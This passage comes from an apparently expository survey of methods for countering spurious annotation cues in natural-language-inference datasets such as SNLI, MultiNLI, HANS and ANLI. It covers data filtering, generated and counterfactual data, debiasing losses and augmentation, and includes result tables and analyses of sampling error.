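|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 76.8% / 65.3% | 94.6% / 62.5% | 48.9% / 53.8% |
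| 0.6 | 19.8% | 83.6% / 78.6% | 96.6% / 79.4% | 62.2% / 63.6% |
| 0.7 | 43.8% | 85.9% / 83.8% | 97.2% / 88.2% | 64.2% / 68.8% |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 86.9% / 86.2% | 97.3% / 92.1% | 67.9% / 70.9% |
| No deletion | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |

At a threshold of 0.8, ESIM gained 2.7 points on Hard items compared with training on the full set, but lost 1.4 points overall. The gain is about the size of the sampling error for 327 items. On Hard items, InferSent and DAM gained only 1.1 and 0.5 points over full training, but all three models beat their random controls by 2.5 to 3.4 points. Deleting the selected third of the data is therefore better for Hard items than deleting a random third, but not clearly much better than deleting nothing.

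At 0.5, about 22,000 items remain and ESIM's overall accuracy falls to 65.3%. Roughly half of that drop comes from the smaller training set, since a random subset of the same size gives 76.8%. The random subsets also show that ESIM needs little data to pick up the cues. Trained on only 4% of SNLI, it already gets 94.6% of the Easy items right but less than half of the Hard ones.

MultiNLI has weaker patterns, and a threshold of 0.8 did not improve any of the three models on its Hard items compared with full training. A threshold of 0.6, which keeps 53.1% of the items, raised InferSent's Hard accuracy by 5.3 points and ESIM's by 0.8, but lowered their overall accuracy by 2.9 and 3.5 points.

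Gururangan and colleagues' warnings about deletion also apply here. Deletion can turn "no" into a cue against contradiction, and it can remove useful lessons, such as that a dog is an animal. Liu and colleagues reply that their patterns are mostly phrases such as "There are no", which reflect the workers' phrasing, so deleting them leaves most uses of the individual words in place.

This reply fits MultiNLI better than SNLI. In SNLI, the word "no" goes with contradiction 82.7% of the time, so it is a strong pattern by itself even at a threshold of 0.8. "Animal" goes with entailment 68.5% of the time, so it counts as one at 0.6. The rule still seems to avoid the reversed cue, but for a different reason, which is that, as described, it deletes any item containing a strong pattern, whatever the item's label. It therefore removes both the contradictions with "no" and the few entailments with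 "no" that could have taught a model not to rely on the word.

### Adversarial filtering

Deleting by pattern works only for cues that someone can write down as phrases. AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") instead deletes the items that a simple classifier finds too easy, for whatever reason. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a dataset of pronoun puzzles, as a cheaper version of an earlier method that had to retrain a large model in every round. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

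1. Train RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training set, then set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn each remaining item into a fixed vector.
2. Split the remaining items at random 64 times. Each time, train a linear classifier on 50,000 of the vectors and let it predict the labels of all the others.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct. An item only receives predictions from classifiers that did not train on it, so memorising cannot raise its score.
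4. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 on what is left, until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75 or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The repetition matters because deleting one batch changes how predictable the remaining items are. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the items that were left, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

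To test whether filtering improves the training data, they trained RoBERTa-large on the 182,000 SNLI items they kept. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI (550,000) | 88.4% (2.2) | 28.2% (3.4) | 21.7% (7.1) |
| Random subset (182,000) | 56.6% (14.7) | 19.6% (5.6) | 13.8% (2.9) |
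| Filtered subset (182,000) | 94.1% (3.5) | 46.3% (6.0) | 38.5% (15.2) |

Training on the filtered third of SNLI gives better results on the non-entailed half of HANS than training on the whole corpus, and far better results than training on a random third. The filter uses no information about word overlap, so this is some evidence that it can remove cues that nobody has described. However, the figures leave out the entailed half of HANS, and a model that had become more likely to answer "neutral" would also score higher on the non-entailed half. Filtering could have this effect because, as Le Bras and colleagues mention, it leaves many more neutral items than contradictions. On the stress tests, training on the filtered data instead of full SNLI made little difference, changing scores by between −1.5 and +1.2 points.

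Le Bras and colleagues also propose the filtered data as a harder benchmark. When a stricter filter keeps 92,000 training items and the development set is filtered too, RoBERTa's accuracy falls from 92.6% to 62.6%. A random training set of the same size gives 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the drop. Hypothesis-only RoBERTa falls from 72.0% to 48.5%. On MultiNLI, the same filtering lowers RoBERTa from 90.3% to 66.2% and hypothesis-only RoBERTa from 60.3% to 44.4%.

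Much of RoBERTa's 30-point drop occurs because the filter deletes items that are easy to classify using RoBERTa's own vectors. When the filter used vectors from ESIM instead, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only to 78.9%. Human accuracy, estimated from SNLI's original annotations, also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

The surviving items help explain the human figure. One has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", and is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it an entailment. Classifiers rarely predict doubtful labels, so a filter that deletes predictable items leaves a higher proportion of doubtful ones. It also deletes sound, simple inferences, such as an item whose premise has a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles". Le Bras and colleagues accept that losing genuinely easy examples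 may be a limitation of any model-based filter.

### Generating new items and filtering them

Filtering can only shrink a dataset. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) use a language model to write new items and keep those that make the whole set more balanced.

Their generator is GPT-2, fine-tuned to produce a premise, then a label, then a hypothesis. At first, many of its labels did not match its sentences. They therefore added a loss term that lowers the probability of each hypothesis when it is paired with a wrong label.

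They then select items by *z-filtering*, which uses the z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues to measure how strongly each feature is associated with a label. The features are single words and word pairs, hypothesis length, the ratio of hypothesis length to premise length, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. The filter builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it lists the features most strongly associated with each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any item that has a feature listed for that item's label.

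Suppose "nobody" is on the list for contradiction. The filter rejects another contradiction containing "nobody" but accepts an entailment containing it. If it accepts enough such entailments, "nobody" drops off the list and the filter accepts contradictions containing the word again. The procedure therefore pushes the data towards balance, as Gururangan and colleagues had recommended, whereas *HypoNLI*'s rule removes all uses of the word.

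The filter rejected about 85% of the items produced by a GPT-2 generator trained on SNLI, because the generator had learned the workers' habits along with the task. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further, rewarding it for the kind of SNLI item that the filter accepts and penalising the words that had caused rejections. Finally, they discarded generated items whose labels had low probability under a RoBERTa-large model trained on the original corpus.

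They tested several ways of combining the data. In the table, "Added" means they kept the whole original corpus and added generated items that passed the filter. "Filtered and added" means they also filtered the original corpus. The main model is BERT base, and the MultiNLI columns show results on the matched test set.

| Training data and loss | SNLI | SNLI Hard | MultiNLI | MultiNLI Hard | HANS |
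|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% |
| Added | 90.7% | 81.8% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Filtered and added | 88.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| Original, product of experts | 90.3% | 82.9% | 84.7% | 77.5% | 63.4% |
| Filtered and added, product of experts | 87.7% | 84.5% | – | – | – |
| Added, product of experts | – | – | 85.4% | 80.0% | 68.8% |

Adding items without deleting any raises Hard accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy, which few of the methods in the previous two sections managed. Also filtering the original corpus gives larger gains on Hard items and HANS but, as with earlier methods, lowers accuracy elsewhere. On SNLI, the implied accuracy on Easy items falls from about 95% to 91%. Combining the new data with product of experts improves Hard accuracy further, so the benefits of the two approaches do not fully overlap.

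Part of the improvement may come from more data and the use of a stronger model, rather than from balance. The new SNLI training sets have between 928,000 and 1,142,000 items, compared with 549,000 originally, and RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, helped to choose which labels to trust. However, RoBERTa also relies on the cues to some extent, so it may discard correctly labelled items that go against them.

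The 13-point gain on HANS also starts from an unusually low baseline. Ordinary BERT scored about 62% in most of the studies described earlier, and the final score of 67.7% is within the range that loss-based methods reached. Five runs with the added data had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, more than twice that of the baseline.

The gains shrink as the main model improves. With the added data, HANS accuracy rose by 8.2 points for BERT, 5.0 for RoBERTa base and 2.9 for RoBERTa large. On the matched Hard items in the MultiNLI development set, the gains were 2.6, 1.4 and 0.3 points. On SNLI Hard, the gains from filtered and added data fell less steeply, from 2.5 points for BERT to 1.7 for RoBERTa base and 1.5 for RoBERTa large.

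### Editing items so that the label changes

A more targeted way to break a cue is to add a nearly identical item that contains the cue but has a different label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to create such items through *counterfactual* edits. A worker received an SNLI item and a new label, and had to change either the premise or the hypothesis just enough to make the new label correct. Other workers checked the results. Each original item received four edits, one to the premise and one to the hypothesis for each of the two other labels. This produced 6,664 edited training pairs from about 1,670 originals.

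If a worker edits only the premise, the same hypothesis appears once with each label, so it cannot reveal the label. If a worker edits the hypothesis, they are again writing a sentence to fit a label and can fall back on old habits. In one item, the premise mentions an older man with glasses, and the original hypothesis, a contradiction, is "The man has no glasses". For the entailment, the worker wrote "The man wears glasses". This edit changes the label by removing the negation, which reinforces the usual association between "no" and contradiction.

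BERT trained on the original pairs lost more than 30 points on pairs with an edited premise. Training on both original and edited pairs significantly improved its performance on all the test sets. A hypothesis-only model trained on the combined data was not appreciably better than guessing. But the edited test pairs were made the same way as the edited training pairs, so these results do not show that a model becomes robust to other kinds of changes.

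Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested that separately. They trained RoBERTa base on three sets: the 8,300 originals and edits, 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and the 1,700 originals alone. They trained the model 20 times in each round, with varying settings, and drew five samples of ordinary items.

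On MultiNLI, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary SNLI items. The edits therefore seem to have helped only by adding more data. Results on most of the diagnostic tests were similar. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, the edited set gave worse results than either of the others. Huang and colleagues speculate that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, as edits like the one about the glasses would.

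Minimal editing also gives a model less varied language to learn from. The edited set contains 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Huang and colleagues assume that editing an item takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, edits offer no clear value as training data under the methods used so far. Khashabi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no reading questions when an edit cost as much as a new item.

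The experiment's three training sets are all tiny next to SNLI's 550,000 items, so it does not show what the same edits would do if added to the full corpus. The models also did so badly on HANS (consistently below 3%) that Huang and colleagues could not use it to compare them.

### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Language models have since made edits much cheaper. In his December 2025 study, Román Jaimes took SNLI items containing the word pairs that his measure ranks highest for each label, such as "nobody is", and had GPT-5-mini edit the premise so that the label changed. The hypothesis stayed the same, which avoids the problem with the glasses. For example, for the hypothesis "The boys are outside", the model edited a premise about two boys on a trampoline to put them indoors. Jaimes then had both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check each edit, and kept only those that passed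 both checks.

He first trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI, then fine-tuned it on 14,631 originals and an edited version of each. In a second setup, which he calls *dynamic balanced sampling*, he added a fresh sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI items to each of the three passes through these pairs to stop the model from forgetting the original task.

The test used 468 original items from SNLI's validation set and an edited version of each. He reports accuracy and *consistency*, the share of pairs for which the model gets both versions right. A hypothesis-only model scores zero on consistency because it must give both versions the same answer.

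| Training | SNLI validation | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned with fresh SNLI items | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary items recovers most of the lost SNLI accuracy without reducing consistency. The 17.5-point gain is much too large to be sampling error.

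The test data is not independent of the training data, however, because the same language models wrote and judged the edits in both, following the same instructions and starting from items with the same kinds of word pair. Román Jaimes checked the validation edits by hand, which helps with wrong labels but not with a shared style. He does not report results on HANS or on either kind of Hard subset.

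Two features of the pipeline could raise a model's score without improving its inference. First, the edits never produce neutral items. They turn entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral items into one or the other. As a result, only a sixth of the items in the training pairs and the test are neutral, and a model can score higher by learning to answer "neutral" less often. The same shift may explain part of the drop on ordinary SNLI when models were trained on the pairs alone.

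Second, the judges were told to treat anything the new premise does not mention as absent from the scene. This is stricter than the ordinary SNLI convention, under which a hypothesis can add an unmentioned detail and be neutral. A model fine-tuned on these pairs can learn the stricter convention and score higher on the test by applying it. Huang and colleagues' negative result is compatible with this positive one, since theirs measures transfer to other data and this one measures performance on more edits of the same kind.

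### Collecting data with a model in the loop

All of these methods repair a dataset after people have written it. Gururangan and colleagues suggested intervening while workers are still writing, for instance by having a baseline model flag items that seem to rely on an overused trick.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) builds a whole dataset, ANLI, around a similar idea. A worker sees a short passage and a target label, then tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but that a trained model will misclassify. The worker sees the model's prediction immediately and can try again if it is correct. If it is wrong, other people check the worker's label. Collection ran in three rounds, and the second and third used stronger models than the first.

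This changes the quickest solution for a worker. In SNLI, writing "Nobody is outside" was an easy way to produce a contradiction. A model trained on SNLI has already learned to associate such sentences with contradiction, so the same sentence would not fool it in ANLI. The resulting items are hard even for models trained on them. In Le Bras and colleagues' experiments, a RoBERTa-large model trained on SNLI and then on each round's own training data scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% on the three rounds. Starting from filtered SNLI raised these scores to 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%, though each figure seems to come from a single run.

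The weakness of such a dataset is that its items depend on the model they were written to fool. Huang and colleagues avoided ANLI for this reason. If the model associates "nobody" with contradiction, the items that fool it will tend to use "nobody" with other labels, which again reverses the cue. Changing the model between rounds should reduce this effect, but each new model has its own biases. Workers still write every hypothesis to fit a label, so they may develop favourite tricks for fooling a model, just as SNLI's workers had favourite ways of contradicting a caption.

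### How far balancing can go

Z-filtering and counterfactual editing both aim to produce data in which no simple feature predicts the label. In the opinion paper *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that this aim is too weak and too strong.

Balancing individual features is too weak because combinations of balanced features can still predict the label. In an extreme case, Feng and colleagues planted code words in SNLI so that each word was perfectly balanced but each pair determined the answer. Balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on would eventually mean balancing complete items. The same premise and hypothesis would then receive every label equally often, leaving nothing to learn. Balancing therefore has to stop before that point, and a more powerful model may find the correlations that remain in longer combinations.

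Perfect balancing is too strong because some of the correlations it removes reflect knowledge of the world. In the dataset where hypotheses state that experts or campaigns were sentient, perfect balance would require sentient campaigns to be as common as sentient experts. A model trained on such data would have to unlearn something true. The alternatives Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest include giving items richer context, allowing models to decline to answer, and relying less on fine-tuning with large training sets.

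The second objection is weaker for NLI than for most tasks, because an NLI label is meant to describe how two texts relate. A model that has learned that people are sentient may still need the premise to decide whether a hypothesis follows. The first objection is harder to answer. AFLite targets any regularity a linear classifier can find, yet a hypothesis-only model still scored 48.5% on SNLI after filtering, although the uneven labels in the filtered data may account for some of that.

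### The value of a few counterexamples

Training data may not need to be perfectly balanced. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models such as BERT do better than older ones on tests like HANS because they generalise from the small number of training items in which the shortcut fails. When these counterexamples are very scarce, pretrained models do as badly as models trained from scratch. Training on related tasks at the same time helped, mainly because it improved what the models learned from the counterexamples.

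By this account, the 261 MultiNLI items that contradict the word-overlap assumption matter far more than their share of the corpus suggests, and a method that changes the data should be judged partly by how it affects such items. *HypoNLI*'s rule appears to delete counterexamples along with the items that follow the cue. Z-filtering keeps counterexamples and uses the generator to produce more.

It also suggests where counterfactual edits are most likely to be worth making. In SNLI's training set, "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, so an ordinary model has no counterexample to generalise from, however good its pretraining. A few dozen edited premises that make such hypotheses true could make a large difference. For a much weaker cue like "in the", the corpus already contains thousands of exceptions.

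## Defending against several attacks at once

Most of the methods described so far target one known cue, and researchers usually judge them on the adversarial set built around it. Liu and colleagues tested defences more broadly, applying each one to BERT base trained on MultiNLI and scoring the result on their collection of adversarial tests and four other NLI datasets. Most of their figures are medians of three runs. They chose which trained model to keep by accuracy on ordinary development data, so the adversarial tests did not influence the choice.

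### One bias-only model at a time

They used bias-only models for three known cues:

- For word overlap, they reused the bias-only model from Clark and colleagues.
- For hypothesis-only cues, they trained RoBERTa base on hypotheses without premises. It labelled 60.4% of the mismatched MultiNLI items correctly, about 8 points more than fastText had.
- For length, they trained a classifier on the lengths of the two sentences, their mean and their difference. It reached 41.3%, about 6 points above the majority label.

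They then trained BERT against each bias-only model twice, once with reweighting (RW) and once with product of experts (PoE). All figures are accuracies in per cent, except the average for other NLI data, which includes one correlation score.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Overlap, RW | Overlap, PoE | Hypothesis, RW | Hypothesis, PoE | Length, RW | Length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-hard | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
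| Pattern-hard | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Compositionality | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swap | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| Other NLI data | 58.0 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
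| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

Using product of experts to train against overlap raises accuracy on HANS, which tests for that bias, from 63.8% to 71.0%, a gain similar to those in other studies. But accuracy falls on both hypothesis-only tests, with the larger drop on the pattern-hard set, from 73.9% to 70.1%. Accuracy on lexical inference improves, possibly for the same reason as on HANS. About nine tenths of the lexical items are contradictions, so a model that has become less likely to answer "entailment" could score higher on both.

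Training against the hypothesis-only model barely changes the scores it is meant to improve. Reweighting raises the classifier-hard score from 72.2% to 72.6% and the pattern-hard score from 73.9% to 74.7%, while product of experts lowers them to 71.8% and 73.0%. Other researchers got larger gains with the same model and loss. Utama and colleagues gained 3 points on Hard MultiNLI items with product of experts, and the figures from Xiong and colleagues imply a gain of about 4 points on the pattern-hard set.

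The bias-only model learned MultiNLI's cues, but the classifier-hard items come from SNLI, which could explain the weak result on those items. This mismatch cannot explain the pattern-hard result, because those items come from MultiNLI. Another possible explanation is that RoBERTa had memorised some of the training examples it was then used to score. It would then appear to solve even examples that go against the cues, and those valuable examples would lose influence along with the easy ones. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

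The length results are the strangest. A bias-only model with 41.3% accuracy should rarely be confident, so reweighting should give most examples similar weights and change training little. Yet accuracy falls by 3.2 points on MultiNLI and 6.9 on HANS, and rises by only 0.4 on the length-mismatch test, the intended target. MultiNLI accuracy varied by only 1.2 points across the 100 ordinary runs that McCoy and colleagues trained. Something other than the bias-only model's predictions may have affected the length runs.

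Ordinary BERT averages 75.1% across the seven adversarial tests in the table. The six debiased models average between 74.2% and 75.7%, so no single bias-only model made BERT much more robust overall.

### How much could be chance

Some of these tests are small. An accuracy *a* measured on *n* items has a 95% sampling margin of about

1.96 × √( a(1 − a) / n )

For the 371 pattern-hard items this is roughly 4.5 points either way, and for the 3,200 or so classifier-hard items it is 1.6.

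Results also vary between training runs. Wu and colleagues later trained BERT base on MultiNLI five times and reported the standard deviation on each test. If Liu and colleagues' runs varied by the same amount and two methods were equally good, the methods' medians over three runs each would differ by less than about 1.9 standard deviations 95% of the time. The last column gives this threshold for each test.

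| Test | Items | Sampling margin | Standard deviation between runs | Margin between two medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-hard | 3,200 | ±1.6 | 0.5 | ±0.9 |
| Pattern-hard | 371 | ±4.5 | 1.4 | ±2.6 |
| HANS | 30,000 | ±0.5 | 2.3 | ±4.3 |
| Compositionality | 650 | ±3.7 | 1.4 | ±2.6 |
| Lexical inference | 9,900 | ±0.7 | 0.9 | ±1.7 |
| Swap | 9,800 | ±0.8 | 1.4 | ±2.6 |
| Stress tests, combined | 60,000 | under ±1 | 0.8 | ±1.5 |

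The sampling margin strictly applies to one score. When two models answer the same items, the margin for the difference between their scores depends on how many items only one of them gets right. If that is a fifth of the items, the margin is about the same as in the table, and if it is a tenth, the margin is almost a third smaller. The table is therefore a reasonable but rough guide for comparing models. The margin for HANS is probably too small, because the HANS items come from only 30 templates.

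By this standard, both HANS gains from overlap debiasing are distinguishable from zero, and so is the lexical gain from product of experts. None of the changes from hypothesis-only debiasing on the two hypothesis-only tests is, and neither is the 3.8-point loss on the pattern-hard set that came with overlap debiasing. Reweighting produced a similar loss on that set, which makes the trade-off more plausible, but both models were tested on the same 371 items, so the same items could have lowered both scores by chance.

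### Combining the three bias-only models

Liu and colleagues then tried to defend against all three cues together.

*Multiplied weights* extends reweighting by multiplying the weights from the three bias-only models. If these models give the correct label probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the final weight is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.024. An example for which all three models give every label equal probability has a weight of 0.30, about twelve times as much. One confident bias-only model can therefore remove an example from training almost completely, even if the example would have trained the main model to avoid one of the other cues.

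*Summed log outputs* extends product of experts:

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b₁ + log b₂ + log b₃)

Multiplying the bias-only models' predictions is valid only if the three cues are independent given the label. They are not, because the hypothesis-only model can detect hypothesis length, which the length model also uses. Suppose two bias-only models both give contradiction a probability of 0.80, and the other two labels 0.10 each, because of the same cue. Multiplying and renormalizing gives contradiction 0.97. If the true probability is 0.80, the best main model will give contradiction only about 0.06 based on that cue, so it will have learned to predict against the cue.

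The *ensemble* combines the outputs of three complete BERT models, each trained by reweighting against a different bias-only model. It doesn't change how the individual models are trained, but it needs about three times as much computation at test time as a single model.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Multiplied weights | Summed log outputs | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-hard | 72.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 |
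| Pattern-hard | 73.9 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Compositionality | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | 86.8 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| Swap | 82.6 | 82.3 | 81.9 | 84.5 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Other NLI data | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 | 84.5 |

Both ways of combining the losses do worse on HANS than ordinary BERT, although each includes the overlap model, which raised HANS accuracy when used alone. The length model may be responsible, since it lowered HANS accuracy on its own. Liu and colleagues did not try combining only the other two models.

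The ensemble does much better, but all of its clear gains are on tests of weaknesses other than hypothesis-only cues. Its HANS score rises by 8.7 points, while its scores on the two hypothesis-only tests change by 0.4 and 0.0. On HANS, it also beats all three of its members, which score 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%. This could happen if the overlap-debiased model misses some real entailments and the other two correct it, but that is a guess without separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items.

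The comparison also lacks an ensemble of three undebiased BERT models. Combining several models often improves accuracy whether or not they are debiased, so the one-point gain on MultiNLI may not come from debiasing. The nearest comparison is an ensemble of three undebiased RoBERTa-large models that Liu and colleagues trained on more data. It scored 77.5% on HANS and 90.6% on MultiNLI, while a single such model scored 79.6% and 90.4%. Ensembling alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole HANS gain for BERT. However, the models and training data differ, and the RoBERTa ensemble's score is not a median of several runs.

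### Adding altered copies of the training data

Liu and colleagues also tried doubling the training set with an altered copy of each item, in one of four ways:

- *Text swap* exchanges the premise and hypothesis. Contradictions keep their label, and an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models assigns new labels to the rest.
- *Synonym substitution* replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives in the hypothesis with synonyms from a dictionary, provided that the surrounding words' vectors stay at least slightly similar.
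- *Masked substitution* hides 30% of those words and replaces each with one of BERT's 100 most likely guesses, chosen at random.
- *Paraphrase* translates the hypothesis into German and back.

These edits can change the correct label. Liu and colleagues had three people label 50 items from each method, and the majority agreed with the assigned label for 84.0% of swapped items, 82.0% of synonym substitutions, 88.1% of masked substitutions and 92.9% of paraphrases. With samples this small, the margins of error are about 7 to 11 points. A strong NLI model agreed with the labels for 76.9% of synonym substitutions, 83.5% of masked substitutions and 94.5% of paraphrases, which supports ranking paraphrase first.

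| Training data | Classifier-hard | Pattern-hard | Compositionality | Lexical | Swap | Stress | HANS | Average | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 63.5 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 83.5 |
| Text swap | 71.7 | 72.8 | 67.4 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 83.7 |
| Synonyms | 69.8 | 72.0 | 65.8 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 71.8 | 83.5 |
| Masked words | 71.0 | 72.8 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 83.6 |
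| Paraphrase | 72.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 85.7 | 83.1 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 73.3 | 83.7 |

Text swap has the highest average, 73.6%, up from 72.4%. More than half of that improvement comes from the swap test, whose items are made by the same edit as the new training items. Without that test, the average rises by only 0.6 points. The 3-point gain on the stress tests is more impressive, because those tests use a different edit.

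Some of the benefit may come from the labels rather than the swapping. The RoBERTa-large ensemble, trained on about 1.35 million items from four datasets, labelled roughly two thirds of the swapped items, so BERT could learn from a stronger model's labels as well as from the new sentence order. Liu and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

They had hoped that swapping would weaken hypothesis-only cues, because premises do not contain the patterns that reveal the label. Instead, both hypothesis-only scores fell slightly, though by less than their margins. One likely reason is that all the original items stay in the training set. A hypothesis with "nobody" is still nearly always a contradiction, because the swapped items put "nobody" in the premise and so provide no counterexamples.

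Synonym substitution clearly lowered classifier-hard accuracy, by 2.4 points. None of the paraphrase gains clearly exceeds its margin, including the 2.7-point gain on HANS. All four methods lowered the average on other NLI datasets by 0.3 to 0.6 points.

### Merging four datasets

A more expensive approach is to train on more human-written data. Liu and colleagues combined MultiNLI and SNLI with ANLI and Diverse NLI (DNLI). Workers wrote ANLI's items to fool a model, while DNLI recasts data from other language tasks as inference pairs. Most of these experiments used RoBERTa base.

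| Training data | Classifier-hard | Pattern-hard | Compositionality | Lexical | Swap | Stress | HANS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNLI only | 38.5 | 48.2 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.9 | 40.9 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| ANLI only | 64.6 | 60.6 | 66.9 | 92.6 | 80.8 | 68.1 | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| SNLI only | 82.2 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 93.2 | 80.7 | 64.6 | 67.4 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI only | 76.6 | 80.9 | 74.1 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 66.4 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
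| MultiNLI and SNLI | 82.8 | 80.1 | 74.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 67.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Those two and DNLI | 82.7 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 92.1 | 84.7 | 68.1 | 75.1 | 79.3 |
| All four | 82.6 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 94.7 | 85.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 80.7 |

Training on all four datasets raises the average from 77.8% to 80.7%, while MultiNLI accuracy stays about the same (87.7%, up from 87.4%). The increase is too large to be chance, but part of it comes from training data that resemble the tests. The classifier-hard items come from SNLI's test set, so adding SNLI's training data makes that test in-distribution. Adding SNLI raises accuracy on it by 6.2 points, and adding DNLI and ANLI brings no further gain.

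The lexical test has a similar problem because most of its premises come from SNLI's training set. Without this test and the classifier-hard set, the average rises by 1.8 points instead of 2.9. The pattern-hard set, which comes from MultiNLI, gains only 0.8 points, well within its margin.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ANLI is more useful than the automatically converted DNLI. Adding DNLI to MultiNLI and SNLI leaves the average almost unchanged, and then adding the smaller ANLI raises it by 1.4 points. This is reasonable evidence, although there is no run with MultiNLI, SNLI and ANLI but without DNLI.

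They also tried giving some datasets more weight. Weighting smaller datasets more heavily gave an average of 80.5%, and weighting each dataset by how well a model trained on it alone had performed gave 80.2%. Neither beat simple merging, even though the second method had a small advantage because its weights depended on scores from the adversarial tests themselves.

The HANS improvement disappeared with a larger model, RoBERTa large, which scored 80.0% on HANS after training on MultiNLI alone and 79.6% after training on all four datasets. Its pattern-hard score rose from 79.2% to 83.8%, but two ensembles trained on the same four datasets scored 81.4% and 81.9%, so a gain of that size may not be typical.

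Liu and colleagues conclude that their methods resist several distinct attacks but not all. Their evidence is even weaker for hypothesis-only cues, because the only large gain for BERT base or RoBERTa base came from adding SNLI data to the training set, and the test was also drawn from SNLI.

### Later methods on the same tests

Later researchers reused the collection to test newer methods more broadly. Wu and colleagues, for example, used it to evaluate their generated and filtered training data. Their ordinary BERT scored 53.5% on HANS and 69.2% on the stress tests, while Liu and colleagues' scored 63.8% and 63.5%. These differences are as large as many of the reported gains, so each method should be compared with a baseline from the same study.

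In their table, Wu and colleagues list Liu and colleagues' augmentation results beside their own baseline. The text-swap model therefore appears to lose 2.7 points on the stress tests, but it gained 3.0 points over the baseline it was trained alongside.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, also generate new training items, but without a list of known cues:

1. They train a "shallow" model on 2,000 examples, as Utama and colleagues did. The probability it gives an item's correct label is that item's bias score.
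2. They sort the training items by this score, divide them into five equal groups and attach a marker for the group to each item.
3. They fine-tune GPT-2 to write an item when given a marker and a label.
4. They request items with a low-bias marker, discard those with doubtful labels and add the rest to the training data.
5. They repeat the procedure five times, producing 200,000 candidates each time.

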